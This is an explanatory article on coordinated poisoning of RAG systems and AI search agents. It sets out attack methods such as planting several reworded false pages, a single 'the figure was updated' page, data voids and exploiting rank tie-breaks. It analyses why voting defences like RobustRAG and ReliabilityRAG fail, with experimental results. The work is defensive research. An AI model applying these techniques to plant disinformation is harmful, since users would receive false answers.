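# Limits of cross-checking when an attacker poisons several of an AI agent's sources

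## How AI agents cross-check sources, and what coordinated poisoning is

Many AI systems answer questions by looking things up. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a fixed body of text, so on its own it has no access to last week's news or a company's private files. It also sometimes makes facts up. Giving it documents to read when a question comes in helps with both problems, but its answers then depend on the quality of the documents. The usual safeguard is corroboration, which means treating agreement between sources as evidence that a claim is true. If four out of five pages give the same date, the date is probably right.

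That reasoning assumes that the pages were written more or less independently. An attacker who writes three of the five can put the same false claim in all three, and a system that checks claims by looking for agreement will find it among those pages.

### From a question to an answer

The simpler of two common designs is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): a system fetches documents for a question and has a language model answer from them. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, an early study of attacks on such systems, describe two steps. In the first, a program called the retriever converts the question into a list of numbers (an embedding) that represents its meaning, and does the same for every text in the collection. It then gives each text $T$ a score for the question $Q$:

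$$S(Q,T)=\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders that produce the two lists, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures how close the lists are. The retriever ranks the texts by score and passes on the best $k$, called the top-k, where $k$ is often five or ten. In the second step, the model receives the question and those $k$ texts and writes an answer from the texts.

The score measures only how close a text is to the question, so a text that is exactly on topic but gets the fact wrong can outrank an accurate one.

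A search agent is a model that issues its own searches, opens pages and decides when it has enough to answer. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, lists three actions the model can take: running a search, opening a page and finding a passage within a page. One search may be enough for a quick lookup. On harder questions the model refines its queries as it reads, and in the long runs that OpenAI calls deep research, it often draws on hundreds of sources. It often consults more pages than it cites, so a user who checks every citation may still miss pages that shaped the answer.

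Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a more elaborate version. A lead agent makes a plan and assigns parts of it to subagents, which search in parallel and report back. The lead agent combines their reports and decides whether to start another round. When it stops, a separate agent adds the citations. Anthropic's instructions call for one agent and three to ten tool calls for simple fact-finding, and more than ten subagents for complex research. Because the lead agent works from reports, it can mistake two subagents' reports of the same bad page for separate findings.

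The two designs also differ in who controls the collection. A RAG system usually draws on a local, curated set of documents (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *SAFESEARCH*), and its developer can find and remove bad ones. A search agent depends on the open web and a search company's ranking. Dong and colleagues sampled 8,933 top-ranked results for the kinds of queries users type, and 380 of them (4.3%) came from content farms or similarly poor sites, with no attacker involved. Agents can make this worse by choosing poor sources from the results. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that its early research agents consistently chose content farms built to rank well in search instead of more authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs. Adding rules about source quality to the agents' instructions helped.

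### What the attacker can and cannot do

Coordinated poisoning means planting several documents that differ in wording but support the same false claim. The different wording matters because software can easily find and discard copies.

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what they assume the attacker can do. Here the attacker can publish or edit some documents but cannot change the model, the retriever or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). In the experiments of Zou and colleagues, the attacker also cannot read the document collection or query the model that answers from it. The experiments cover attackers who know nothing about the retriever's inner workings and attackers who can inspect them. Inspection is realistic for the many retrievers that anyone can download.

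Attackers can poison sources without breaking into any system. Zou and colleagues say they can edit Wikipedia, post fake news or run their own website, and that an insider can add a file to a company's private collection.

A planted text has to rank high enough for the retriever to fetch it, and it then has to lead the model to the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues tested these two conditions separately on Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions, with PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model. When texts met only the ranking condition, the retriever fetched all of them, but the model gave the attacker's answer on just 3% of questions. False texts written without regard to ranking reached the top five results about half the time, and the model gave the attacker's answer on 69% of questions. Texts that met both conditions raised this to 97%. The models are old now, but the 69% result suggests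 that an attacker can often succeed with ordinary disinformation.

People often confuse coordinated poisoning with prompt injection and training-data poisoning. In coordinated poisoning, the planted pages contain only false statements presented as fact, and the model itself is unchanged. Prompt injection hides instructions in a page for the model to obey, while training-data poisoning changes the model by corrupting the text it learns from. The field's terminology does not always separate false information from injected instructions. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers both. The difference matters in practice because a filter that looks for commands will find none in a page that only gets a number wrong.

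### Three pages out of five

In an invented example, a tenant asks an AI assistant how long her carbon monoxide alarm, a Tarnbrook K2, lasts before she has to replace it. The true answer is seven years, but a dealer with a warehouse full of ageing K2s would prefer the answer to be ten. The dealer writes a blog post about moving into a new flat, a forum reply under the name of an electrician, and a comparison of alarms on a review site. The three texts share no sentences, but the dealer claims in each that the K2 lasts ten years.

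The retriever scores the collection against the tenant's question and returns a top five:

| Rank | Page | Life of the alarm | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forum reply by "an electrician" | ten years | the attacker |
| 2 | Manufacturer's manual | seven years | the manufacturer |
| 3 | Blog post on moving house | ten years | the attacker |
| 4 | Comparison on a review site | ten years | the attacker |
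| 5 | Hardware shop's listing | seven years | the shop, copying the manual |

The model is not told who wrote each text. It receives five relevant texts, of which three give the K2 alarm's life as ten years and two as seven. An instruction to cross-check does not help if the model only counts how many texts give each answer. The tenant reads that her alarm lasts ten years, with three links underneath, where the correct answer would have had two. A search agent that noticed the conflict might search again for the K2's ten-year life, but the dealer's pages best match that query.

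The number of planted documents among the top-k for a given question is the poison occupancy. Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, write it as

$$m_k(q)=\big|\,\mathcal{R}_k(q;\,C\cup P_{\mathrm{adv}})\cap P_{\mathrm{adv}}\,\big|$$

where $C$ is the honest collection, $P_{\mathrm{adv}}$ the set of planted documents, and $\mathcal{R}_k$ the top-k that the retriever returns for the question $q$ from the two together. Li and colleagues call a question exposed when $m_k\geq 1$. The attacker holds a majority when $m_k>\lfloor k/2\rfloor$, which means three documents out of five or six out of ten. For the tenant's question the occupancy is three.

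If the dealer's three pages were added to the 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts that Zou and colleagues used for Natural Questions, they would be about one in 900,000 of the texts in the collection but still 60% of what the model reads. In the largest collection the researchers used, 8,841,823 texts from the web, the planted pages would be about one in 2.9 million and still 60% of what the model reads. This is because they compete only with the handful of texts about this alarm, not with the whole collection. In a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, they have almost no competition.

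In an experiment in *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), ten planted documents in an index of 100,000 filled all ten retrieved places. Attackers are not always this successful. When Li and colleagues tested three planted passages per question, these made up a majority of the retrieved passages in 52.9% of attacked runs, and in 19.9% when they first had to get through a keyword search of the whole collection.

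### How researchers count a successful attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives or endorses the attacker's answer. Researchers measure it differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful when the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the system's output. This check is quick, but it can count a reply that mentions the false claim only to reject it. For GPT-4 in the harder setting, they measured a success rate of 97% by text matching and 92% by hand. Li and colleagues also match text, but their main figure leaves out questions for which no planted passage reached the top five. Against an undefended system, the attack success rate is 57.6% on that measure and 54.7% over all attacked questions. The gap is small only because a planted passage reached the top five for nearly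 every question.

Dong and colleagues use a second model as a judge, with a checklist for each case, and people agreed with its verdicts more than 95% of the time. The rate of bad outcomes they report covers advertising, bias, harmful advice and injected instructions as well as misinformation. They plant at most one page per question, so their results are little evidence about coordinated poisoning. They also kept only test cases in which a baseline agent had already produced the bad outcome, so a high rate does not estimate how often an ordinary search goes wrong.

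Clean accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly when nobody has planted anything. A defence can lower it, because a system that discards or distrusts documents will sometimes throw away good ones. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, a small open model with 7 billion parameters had a clean accuracy of 32.8% on Natural Questions, and it answered 15.5% correctly without any documents. The second figure measures model memory, which is what a model can answer from its training alone (papers call it parametric knowledge). The attacker cannot edit this memory, so it could serve as a check on retrieved text. However, Li and colleagues note that it is least informative when retrieval is needed because the model lacks the answer, as is probably the case with the tenant's alarm.

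### The checks on offer

Cross-checking sources is standard advice. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its guide for people who build on Claude, recommends asking the model to verify information across multiple sources. Researchers have built the same idea into software as the consensus defence, which gives the answer supported by the largest consistent group of documents. For the tenant's question, the dealer's documents form the largest group, so the defence would give the dealer's answer.

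The guide from Anthropic is much stricter about doses of over-the-counter medicine for children. When someone asks for one, Claude is to find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy, for instance on DailyMed, a US government database of medicine labels. If it cannot find the label, it is to give no dose and refer the person to a pharmacist or doctor. The official copy serves as an outside anchor, a check whose result an attacker cannot change by publishing more pages, such as blog posts with the wrong dose.

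An agent or its developer can choose among nine checks, alone or in combination:

- Counting agreeing sources: go with the answer that most of the retrieved documents support.
- Searching again: run a new query and see whether the first answer holds up.
- Removing near-duplicates: drop any document that closely resembles one already in the set, so that copies do not add votes.
- Asking a second model, or holding a debate between models: have another model judge the evidence or argue the opposite side.
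- Splitting a claim into parts: check each name, date and figure separately.
- Comparing with model memory: put the question to the model without documents and look for a clash.
- Weighing who published a page: favour some publishers over others, for example with the lists of up to 100 allowed or blocked domains in the search tool from OpenAI.
- Consulting an outside anchor: look the claim up in an official register or a signed document.
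- Declining to answer: tell the user that the sources conflict, or that none of them is good enough.

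## Theory: when agreement between sources stops being evidence

Counting agreeing sources is the simplest of these checks, and several of the others depend on it. How strongly the count supports a claim depends on how the pages came to agree, and a small probability model shows why.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a page supports a claim with probability $p=0.8$ if the claim is true and $q=0.2$ if it is false, and that pages err independently of one another. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief from evidence, is easiest to apply to odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each supporting page multiplies the odds by $p/q=4$, so $k$ supporting pages multiply them by $4^k$. Three such pages multiply the odds by 64, which would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 98.5%.

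Now add a probability $a=0.05$ that an attacker controls every page the reader sees and uses them all to push the falsehood. If the claim is true, $k$ pages can all support it only when there is no attacker, which has probability $(1-a)p^k$. If the claim is false, either $k$ honest pages all made the same mistake or the attacker wrote them. The multiplier becomes

$$M(k)=\frac{(1-a)\,p^k}{(1-a)\,q^k+a}$$

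| Agreeing pages | Multiplier, no attacker | Multiplier, 5% chance of an attacker | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 3 | 64 | 8.4 | 89% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 6.2 | 86% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 2.0 | 67% |
| 14 | about 270 million | 0.84 | 46% |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 0.22 | 18% |

The values of $p$, $q$ and $a$ are illustrative, so only the overall pattern matters. Agreement helps up to three pages, then helps less and less, and from the fourteenth page on it counts against the claim.

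The first few agreeing pages help because honest pages are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Four would do so only 0.16% of the time, so nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the possibility of an attacker. More agreement cannot reduce that doubt, since an attacker who controls every page can make them all agree. Honest pages also become less likely to all agree as their number grows. If each supports a true claim 80% of the time, fourteen will all do so only 4.4% of the time. If the initial chance of an attack was 5%, an attack is then the more likely explanation for fourteen pages agreeing.

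In this model, a dissenting page can therefore make the claim more credible. If four pages support the claim and one contradicts it, the odds that it is true are multiplied by 64, compared with 6.2 if all five support it, because the attacker never leaves a dissenting page. A real attacker who knew that an agent reasoned this way could plant a weak dissenting page, so the result is a poor basis for a rule.

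These results depend mostly on two assumptions, the values of $a$ and $p$. The value of $a$ limits how strong the evidence from agreement can be. Even if honest pages never missed a true claim ($p=1$), the multiplier would level off at $(1-a)/a=19$. Cutting $a$ to 0.5% raises the peak from 8.4 to about 62. The multiplier declines after the peak because $p$ is below 1. With $p=0.95$, it peaks at about 15 and falls below 1 only at 58 pages. The decline therefore matters for topics on which honest sources often make mistakes or disagree. It is no reason for suspicion when every page gives Paris as the capital of France.

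Control is also all or nothing in the model, whereas the dealer in the carbon monoxide example controlled three of the five pages. The model also assumes that honest pages are independent, which they often aren't. The hardware shop copied its figure from the manual, so even without an attacker, those two pages are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

### Too much agreement

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out the general version of this argument. Its first example is a Roman pot found in Britain that was made either there or in Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element identifies the right country 70% of the time, and a positive result suggests Britain. However, 1% of pots come from makers who added the element, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five positive results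 in a row. With more positive results, it gradually returns to its starting value of 50%, because a long unbroken run makes it more likely that the maker added the element.

They then apply the same calculation to police identity parades. From earlier experiments, they estimate that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They add a small chance that the parade is biased, in which case witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If that chance is 1%, confidence in the suspect's guilt starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if the chance is one in ten thousand, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

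The idea is old. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, had 23 members for ordinary capital cases, and it acquitted the defendant if all 23 voted to convict. In the identity-parade model, the probability of guilt is barely above chance when 23 witnesses are unanimous. Gunn and colleagues don't claim that their curves are exact, since judges talk to each other and real bias varies in degree.

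The odd pots are as likely to be British as Italian, so once a reader suspects that a pot is odd, the tests become worthless and belief returns to where it began. A poisoned search is different because the attacker chooses the false side. Signs of an attack are therefore evidence against the claim, and belief falls below its starting point. Gunn and colleagues consider a milder bias, in which 80% of the odd pots are British and confidence settles at 80% instead of 50%. With an attacker, every "odd" case belongs to a false claim, so confidence falls toward zero.

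Their last example does involve an adversary, who supplies a number and pretends that it is prime. Each round of a standard test lets a non-prime through with probability at most 1/4, so $k$ rounds should let it through with probability at most $4^{-k}$. But suppose there is a probability $p_f$ that a memory error has made the program accept everything. The chance of being fooled is then

$$4^{-k}(1-p_f)+p_f$$

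This has the same form as the denominator of $M(k)$, and no number of rounds brings it below $p_f$. For a program that has sat in ordinary memory for a month, Gunn and colleagues estimate $p_f$ at about $2.6\times10^{-13}$, which is more than $2^{80}$ times the error rate that designers of such systems aim for. Better memory fixes the problem. An agent that keeps searching a topic where the attacker controls all the results is in much the same position as the program that keeps running rounds.

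### When votes are cheap

In the model, the attacker already controls some of the sources. In practice, attackers on the web gain that control mostly by publishing more pages.

John Douceur described the general problem in *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers that don't know each other share work or store each other's files. Such a network might keep copies of a file on several machines, or ask several of them a question and compare the replies. Both precautions rely on different names belonging to different participants. A participant who can register a thousand names can hold all the copies and supply all the replies. Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such an attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

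A vote among web pages has the same weakness. It counts pages, but the reader needs to know how many people separately found something out. If two honest pages give the alarm's life as seven years, the dealer needs three pages to win, and if ten do, he needs eleven. He has to pay for only one more page than there are honest ones, which costs very little for an obscure product. Removing near-duplicates raises the cost only slightly, because a language model can reword each page for him.

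Systems can respond by having someone vouch for identities, as an official register or a signature does, or by making each vote require enough resources that an attacker can cast only a few. Two well-known consensus defences, RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, assume that the attacker is already limited to a few votes, in this case a few pages in the top-k, and they limit what those pages can do.

### RobustRAG: answer separately, then combine

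In ordinary RAG the model reads all the passages together, so one planted passage can affect how it treats the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) prevent this in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* by isolating the passages. Their system, RobustRAG, splits the top-k retrieved passages into small groups, by default one passage each, and asks the model the question once per group. A planted passage can then spoil only the answer from its own group. The system discards "I don't know" answers and combines the rest.

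For multiple-choice questions, combining the answers means taking a majority vote. Free text is harder to combine because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. The keyword version of RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer, so repeating a keyword within one page doesn't raise its count. It keeps the keywords that reach a threshold and asks the model to answer from those alone. In the settings for short questions, the threshold is three answers or a fifth of the answers given, whichever is lower. With ten answers the threshold is two, so two planted pages that agree can get the attacker's keyword onto the list, usually alongside the honest one.

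Another version, for longer texts, adds up the model's probabilities for each possible next word across the passages. If no word is clearly ahead, the system uses the word the model would have chosen from memory, without the documents.

For each question, the guarantee is a lower bound on answer quality that holds whatever the attacker writes in up to $k'$ of the $k$ passages, even if the attacker knows the whole system and the question. For a majority vote, Xiang and colleagues establish it by counting the honest votes that remain after poisoning. When $k'$ planted passages enter the top-k, they push out the $k'$ lowest-ranked honest ones, which leaves $k-k'$ honest votes. If the leading answer among those is ahead by more than $k'$, the attacker's votes cannot overturn it.

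With five places and one planted passage, four honest votes remain, and a 3–1 split among them is enough for the guarantee. With two planted passages, three honest votes remain, and all three must agree. With three, the guarantee cannot hold, because only two honest votes remain and their lead can be at most two.

The guarantee therefore covers only some questions. With one planted passage among ten, Xiang and colleagues could certify a correct answer for about 70% of multiple-choice questions and for 26% to 38% of short-answer questions, depending on the model and method. With five planted among ten, they could certify none. Certification also requires the correct answer and a set of passages known not to be planted, so a deployed system cannot determine whether the guarantee covers a user's question.

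### ReliabilityRAG: find the largest consistent group

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, start in the same way, with one answer per document, but then compare the answers in pairs:

1. A smaller model judges whether the two answers in each pair contradict each other. It performs natural language inference (NLI), which means classifying one statement as following from another, contradicting it or neither.
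2. The system builds a graph with a point for each document and a line between any two that contradict each other.
3. It looks for the largest set of documents with no lines between them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set. For up to 20 documents a computer can simply try every combination.
4. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents.
5. The model answers the question from the documents in that set and sees none of the others.

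Shen and colleagues prove two results about this procedure. The simpler one assumes that the NLI model makes no mistakes, that honest documents never contradict each other and that every honest document contradicts every planted one. If fewer than half the documents are planted ($k'<k/2$), the chosen set consists of exactly the honest documents. This is because the honest documents form a consistent set of more than $k/2$ documents, while any consistent set that includes a planted document must leave out all the honest ones and so contains at most $k'$ documents.

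The second result allows for mistakes by the NLI model but needs a stronger assumption, that at most a fifth of the documents are planted. The probability that a planted document gets into the chosen set then shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows, provided that the model's error rates are low enough. With 20 documents, four of them planted, one choice of the theorem's constants allows the model to miss about 25% of contradictions between honest and planted answers. However, it must report a false contradiction between two honest answers less than 1.6% of the time, which is demanding. In simulations where this false contradiction rate was 5%, the method stayed safe with up to about three planted documents in ten or seven in twenty, so the theorem's conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

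It is less safe to assume that the NLI model's mistakes are independent from one pair to the next. A coordinated attacker who finds a wording that gets past the contradiction test can use it in every planted page, so the mistakes occur together. Shen and colleagues tried to fool the test with a single planted document, using answers of the form "A or B", where A is true. When that document ranked first, it got into the chosen set more often than an ordinary planted one, but it did less harm because the model that wrote the final answer frequently picked A. They did not test several such documents at once.

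### Two planted pages out of five

Both guarantees are correct as stated. Li and colleagues, who tested the two defences against coordinated poisoning, say they don't dispute either guarantee. The problem is what counts towards $k$. Suppose only two of the top five pages, fewer than half, are the dealer's this time.

| Rank | Page | Who wrote it | Answer from this page alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forum reply by "an electrician" | the attacker | ten years |
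| 2 | Manufacturer's manual | the manufacturer | seven years |
| 3 | Blog post on moving house | the attacker | ten years |
| 4 | Hardware shop's listing | the shop, copying the manual | seven years |
| 5 | Advice on where to fit an alarm | a fire service | "I don't know" |

The fifth page is honest and relevant, but it doesn't mention how long the alarm lasts. Both defences discard it, which leaves two honest answers and two planted ones, so a majority vote ties. RobustRAG's keyword method keeps both figures and gives them to the model in alphabetical order, without any passages to help it choose.

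ReliabilityRAG finds two consistent sets of equal size, one with pages 1 and 3 and the other with pages 2 and 4. It breaks the tie by rank and takes pages 1 and 3. The model then answers from the dealer's two pages without the manual, which an undefended system would have included. Keeping the fifth page wouldn't help, because it contradicts none of the other pages and would join both sets.

The theorem still holds, since it requires every honest document to contradict every planted one, but this means the condition is harder to meet than "fewer than half of the top-k". A more useful statement of the requirement, from Xiang and colleagues, is that honest passages that help with the question must outnumber the planted ones.

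Few of the retrieved passages may give the correct answer. Shen and colleagues found that on three standard sets of questions, an average of 31%, 26% and 19% of the passages they retrieved with Google contained the correct answer word for word. These figures are too low, because some of the other passages must have given the answer in different words, but they suggest that three planted pages in a top ten could often match the number of honest pages that give the correct answer. In experiments by Li and colleagues, which used a top five, two planted passages got the attacker's answer through cross-checking defences about half the time.

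The outcome of a tie like this one depends on whether rank is a good guide to honesty. Shen and colleagues argue that high ranks are hard to fake, because search companies have spent over two decades fighting people who try. Xiang and colleagues assume that an attacker can manipulate both rank and timestamps, and they give neither any weight. Shen and colleagues' view seems reasonable for their example of which sedan sells best in the US, where many established sites compete for the top places. It is much less convincing for the Tarnbrook K2, because a high rank is easy to get in a data void. Breaking ties by rank therefore helps the attacker on the questions where ties are most likely.

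### When the attacker writes everything the checker sees

A better voting rule would not help the tenant. The same five pages could also appear if the K2 really lasts ten years and a rival who wants to sell replacements has planted the two pages that give seven. A rule that looks only at the pages must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. This is why neither guarantee holds once the planted pages equal the useful honest ones in number. Xiang and colleagues make this point informally, noting that even a human reader could not answer accurately from such passages alone.

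If the attacker controls everything, the argument gets stronger, because there isn't even a conflict to notice. Let $E$ be all the evidence that a checker sees, including the texts, their order, their dates and the links between them. In one situation the claim is true and independent, honest sources produced $E$. In the other the claim is false and an attacker produced exactly the same $E$. Any rule that uses only $E$ receives identical input both times, so

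$$\Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{real consensus})=\Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{perfect imitation})$$

A checker that accepts 95% of real consensuses also accepts 95% of perfect imitations. A stricter checker rejects more imitations, but it rejects real consensuses at the same rate. In the probability model, the two situations differ in $a$, the chance that somebody is attacking this topic, and nobody can determine $a$ from the pages if the attacker wrote them all.

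The argument applies however much computation the checker does. Counting sources, splitting a claim into parts, asking a second model and holding a debate all process $E$, so none of them can distinguish the two situations if $E$ is the same in both. Searching again can in principle help because it adds to $E$, but only if the new results include something the attacker didn't write. In the closest experimental counterpart, *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), an auditing system that compares claims across sources let mutually supporting planted documents through 70.3% of the time.

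This is a worst case. Real attackers often leave traces that a detector can look for, although none is guaranteed to exist. They may reuse a server, publish everything in the same week or write pages that resemble each other more than honest pages do. However, honest pages about the same fact also tend to resemble each other.

It also doesn't cover partial control. If useful honest pages outnumber the planted ones, the majority is right and the two consensus defences can work. If honest pages are present but outnumbered, the checker can't be sure which side is right, but it can detect that the sources conflict and then decline to answer or look elsewhere. A unanimous set of planted pages gives no such warning, and a system loses the warning if it discards the minority before the model reads anything.

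The argument doesn't cover evidence from outside $E$, such as the model's memory. Xiang and colleagues exclude memory from their analysis, reasoning that a system with reliable memory wouldn't need to retrieve anything. That reasoning is less convincing for well-known facts.

An outside anchor is stronger because its content depends on the truth. For the tenant's alarm, it would be the manual on the manufacturer's site. The assistant has to reach that site by a route the dealer doesn't control, such as an address stored in advance or printed on the alarm. If it searches for "Tarnbrook official manual" and opens the first result, the dealer can plant that page too.

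## Experiments on voting among retrieved documents

The guarantees for RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG hold as long as useful honest passages outnumber the planted ones. That depends on how many texts the attacker plants and how many of those the retriever returns. Experiments since 2024 have measured both, and the most recent ones also show how well voting works when planted passages equal or outnumber the useful honest ones.

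### From five planted texts to one

Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in a system that retrieved five. When the attacker knew nothing about the retriever, the attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of questions, depending on which of eight models and three question sets they used. On Natural Questions, planted texts made up 96% of what the retriever returned, leaving almost no legitimate texts to count in a vote.

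Zou and colleagues tested the attack on Self-RAG and CRAG, two systems that judge retrieved texts before using them, and it still succeeded on 70% to 87% of questions. A text written for one exact question easily passes a relevance check. An agent that could search the same collection several times did better, but still gave the attacker's answer on 52% to 72% of questions.

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) allowed only one planted text per question because they thought it often unrealistic to assume that an attacker can outnumber the honest texts. With this limit, the PoisonedRAG method succeeded on 52% to 75% of the targeted Natural Questions items, depending on the variant and on which of four OpenAI models answered. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded on 85% to 97%. Its single text describes the true answer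 as outdated and the attacker's answer as current.

In the tenant's case, the dealer would need only one page, announcing that the manufacturer has extended the K2's life from seven years to ten. An assistant that checks for contradictions will notice that this page contradicts the manual, but the announcement also explains why: the manual is out of date. This gives the assistant a reason to prefer the dealer's page to the two that disagree with it.

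Extra honest pages also help little if the assistant takes seriously the announcement that the figure changed last month. In the probability model, a page that gives seven years counts against the dealer because few pages would give seven if the truth were ten. But most pages would still give seven if the figure had changed only last month. The assistant would therefore expect to see those pages whether or not the dealer is lying, so each one barely changes the odds.

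The results fit this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues added texts that support the true answer, the success rate of a single ordinary false text fell from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%. Preferring recent sources makes sense for prices, laws and office-holders, but here it helps the attacker.

Screening by a language model helped little. A method designed to detect prompt injection caught 95% of the planted texts that contained instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's. In the CorruptRAG test, it also wrongly flagged 20% of honest texts.

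A third attack, from September 2026, expands the supposed update into a longer story. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) plant one document that acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to a list of supposed authorities. A vote would count the document once, but a model that reads it may treat the list as agreement among several institutions.

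The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions across three question sets and four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. An attack counted as a success if a second model judged that the answer adopted the false claim, and if the system had not given that answer before the attack.

The conditions favoured the attacker. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed at most 127 honest passages alongside 100 planted documents, so nearly half the collection was false. In the most realistic of their three collections, which had 9,139 honest passages, a planted document reached the top five for 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%. The models apparently gave the false answer nearly every time a planted document reached the top five.

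Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues tested their attack against a vote. Voting should do fairly well against a single planted text, which gets only one vote however persuasive its explanation of why the other pages are out of date. Its weakness is the small number of honest votes. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini examine the top five texts for each of 50 Natural Questions items, with no attack under way. For most questions, fewer than three texts gave the correct answer. Two planted texts that agree would at least tie with the correct answer on those questions.

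### How often planted passages form a majority

Li and colleagues measured this directly on 1,000 Natural Questions items. For each one, they had a small language model invent a plausible wrong answer and write three short encyclopedia-style passages supporting it. A keyword search supplied 50 unpoisoned passages per question. A retriever ranked these together with the three planted passages, and the top five went to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They ran this with four random seeds, giving 4,000 attacked cases.

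At least one planted passage reached the top five in 94.1% of cases. All three did in 52.9%, so retrieval alone gave the attacker a majority in any vote that counted each passage equally.

Under attack, the undefended system answered 15.8% of questions correctly, barely more than the model did with no documents. The attack therefore removed nearly all the benefit of retrieval.

The planted passages had an advantage in this experiment because they skipped the keyword search. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which they added the passages to the full collection, so they had to go through the search like any other text. At least one planted passage reached the top five in 76.6% of cases, and all three did in 19.9%.

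Making retrieval harder protected some questions completely but did little for the rest. When a planted passage was retrieved, the undefended system still gave the attacker's answer 51.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% in the main experiment. Over all attacked questions, the rate works out to roughly 40%, down from 54.7%.

### What a vote changes

Li and colleagues then tested RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, which both ask the model for a separate answer from each passage. The two systems gave identical results on every question because the answers were only a few words long. Answers that short either match or don't, so ReliabilityRAG's largest consistent set is the largest group of passages that give the same answer, and that group also wins RobustRAG's vote. The experiment is best read as a test of plain voting on short answers. It did not test the features that set the two systems apart,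 such as RobustRAG's keyword method or ReliabilityRAG's finer judgements about longer answers.

The vote reduced the attack success rate from 57.6% to 51.2%. It also reduced accuracy in the absence of an attack from 32.8% to 21.6%, a drop of about a third. Accuracy probably fell because often only one or two passages contain the answer. When the model answers from each of the other passages separately, it guesses, and a few matching guesses can outvote the correct answer.

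Voting is a poor trade if avoiding one of the attacker's answers is worth as much as keeping one correct answer. It gains 6.4 points on attacked questions and loses 11.2 on clean ones, so it breaks even only if attackers target nearly two thirds of all questions. A developer could still accept the trade where an attacker's answer would do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

The average conceals a large difference between one planted passage and two:

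| Planted passages in the top five | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, voting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | not measured |
| 1 | 48.4% | 22.8% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 51.9% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 59.1% |

The two columns come from different comparisons. For the undefended system, Li and colleagues kept the question and the honest evidence fixed and changed only the number of planted passages, using 510 to 530 questions per seed, so the planted passages caused the differences in that column. For voting, they grouped the questions by how many planted passages the retriever happened to return. Questions for which it returned three may be harder in other ways, so small differences between the columns mean little.

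With no planted passages, the model still gives the attacker's answer 6.4% of the time (first row), because it is a plausible wrong answer. The first planted passage adds 42 points, the second about 6, and the third between 3 and 4. An undefended model thus needs very little corroboration to repeat a false claim.

Voting seems to halve the success rate of a single planted passage, which no other passage supports, but a second planted passage removes nearly all of that benefit. With three, voting does no better than the undefended system. The overall success rate implies that only about one in six exposed questions had a single planted passage, so the conditions in which voting works were rare.

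The system gave the attacker's answer more than half the time, even though only two of the five passages were poisoned. Li and colleagues explain that two passages that support each other can form the largest group when the honest evidence is noisy or inconsistent, much as in the alarm example with two planted pages.

These results are consistent with the two guarantees, because the retrieved passages often didn't meet the guarantees' conditions. Planted passages were the majority in more than half of the cases, and in many of the others the honest passages were too few or too inconsistent. A developer who relies on a guarantee has to know how often real searches meet its conditions.

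The vote did somewhat better when the planted passages were in the full collection and majorities were rarer. It reduced attack success from 51.3% to 41.7%, with a similar loss of clean accuracy.

RobustRAG did worse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. In a run with a single seed, attacks succeeded against RobustRAG 75.1% of the time, slightly more than the 73.5% for the undefended system. RobustRAG gets its protection from reading each passage separately, but this puts unpoisoned passages at a disadvantage on such questions. Each may contain only half of the facts needed, while attackers can put the whole false answer in every passage they plant.

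### Removing near-duplicates

Removing duplicates and near-duplicates, a natural complement to voting, barely reduced attack success in these experiments. Zou and colleagues deleted every text that was identical to another, but the attack's success rate did not change on any of the three question sets, because a language model had written each planted text separately. Li and colleagues compared passages by their embeddings, which can also detect rewording, and lowered attack success by at most about three points.

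Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested a filter based on shared words against groups of six planted passages per question. Each group contained either near-identical copies or reworded versions. The filter caught every group of copies and none of the reworded groups.

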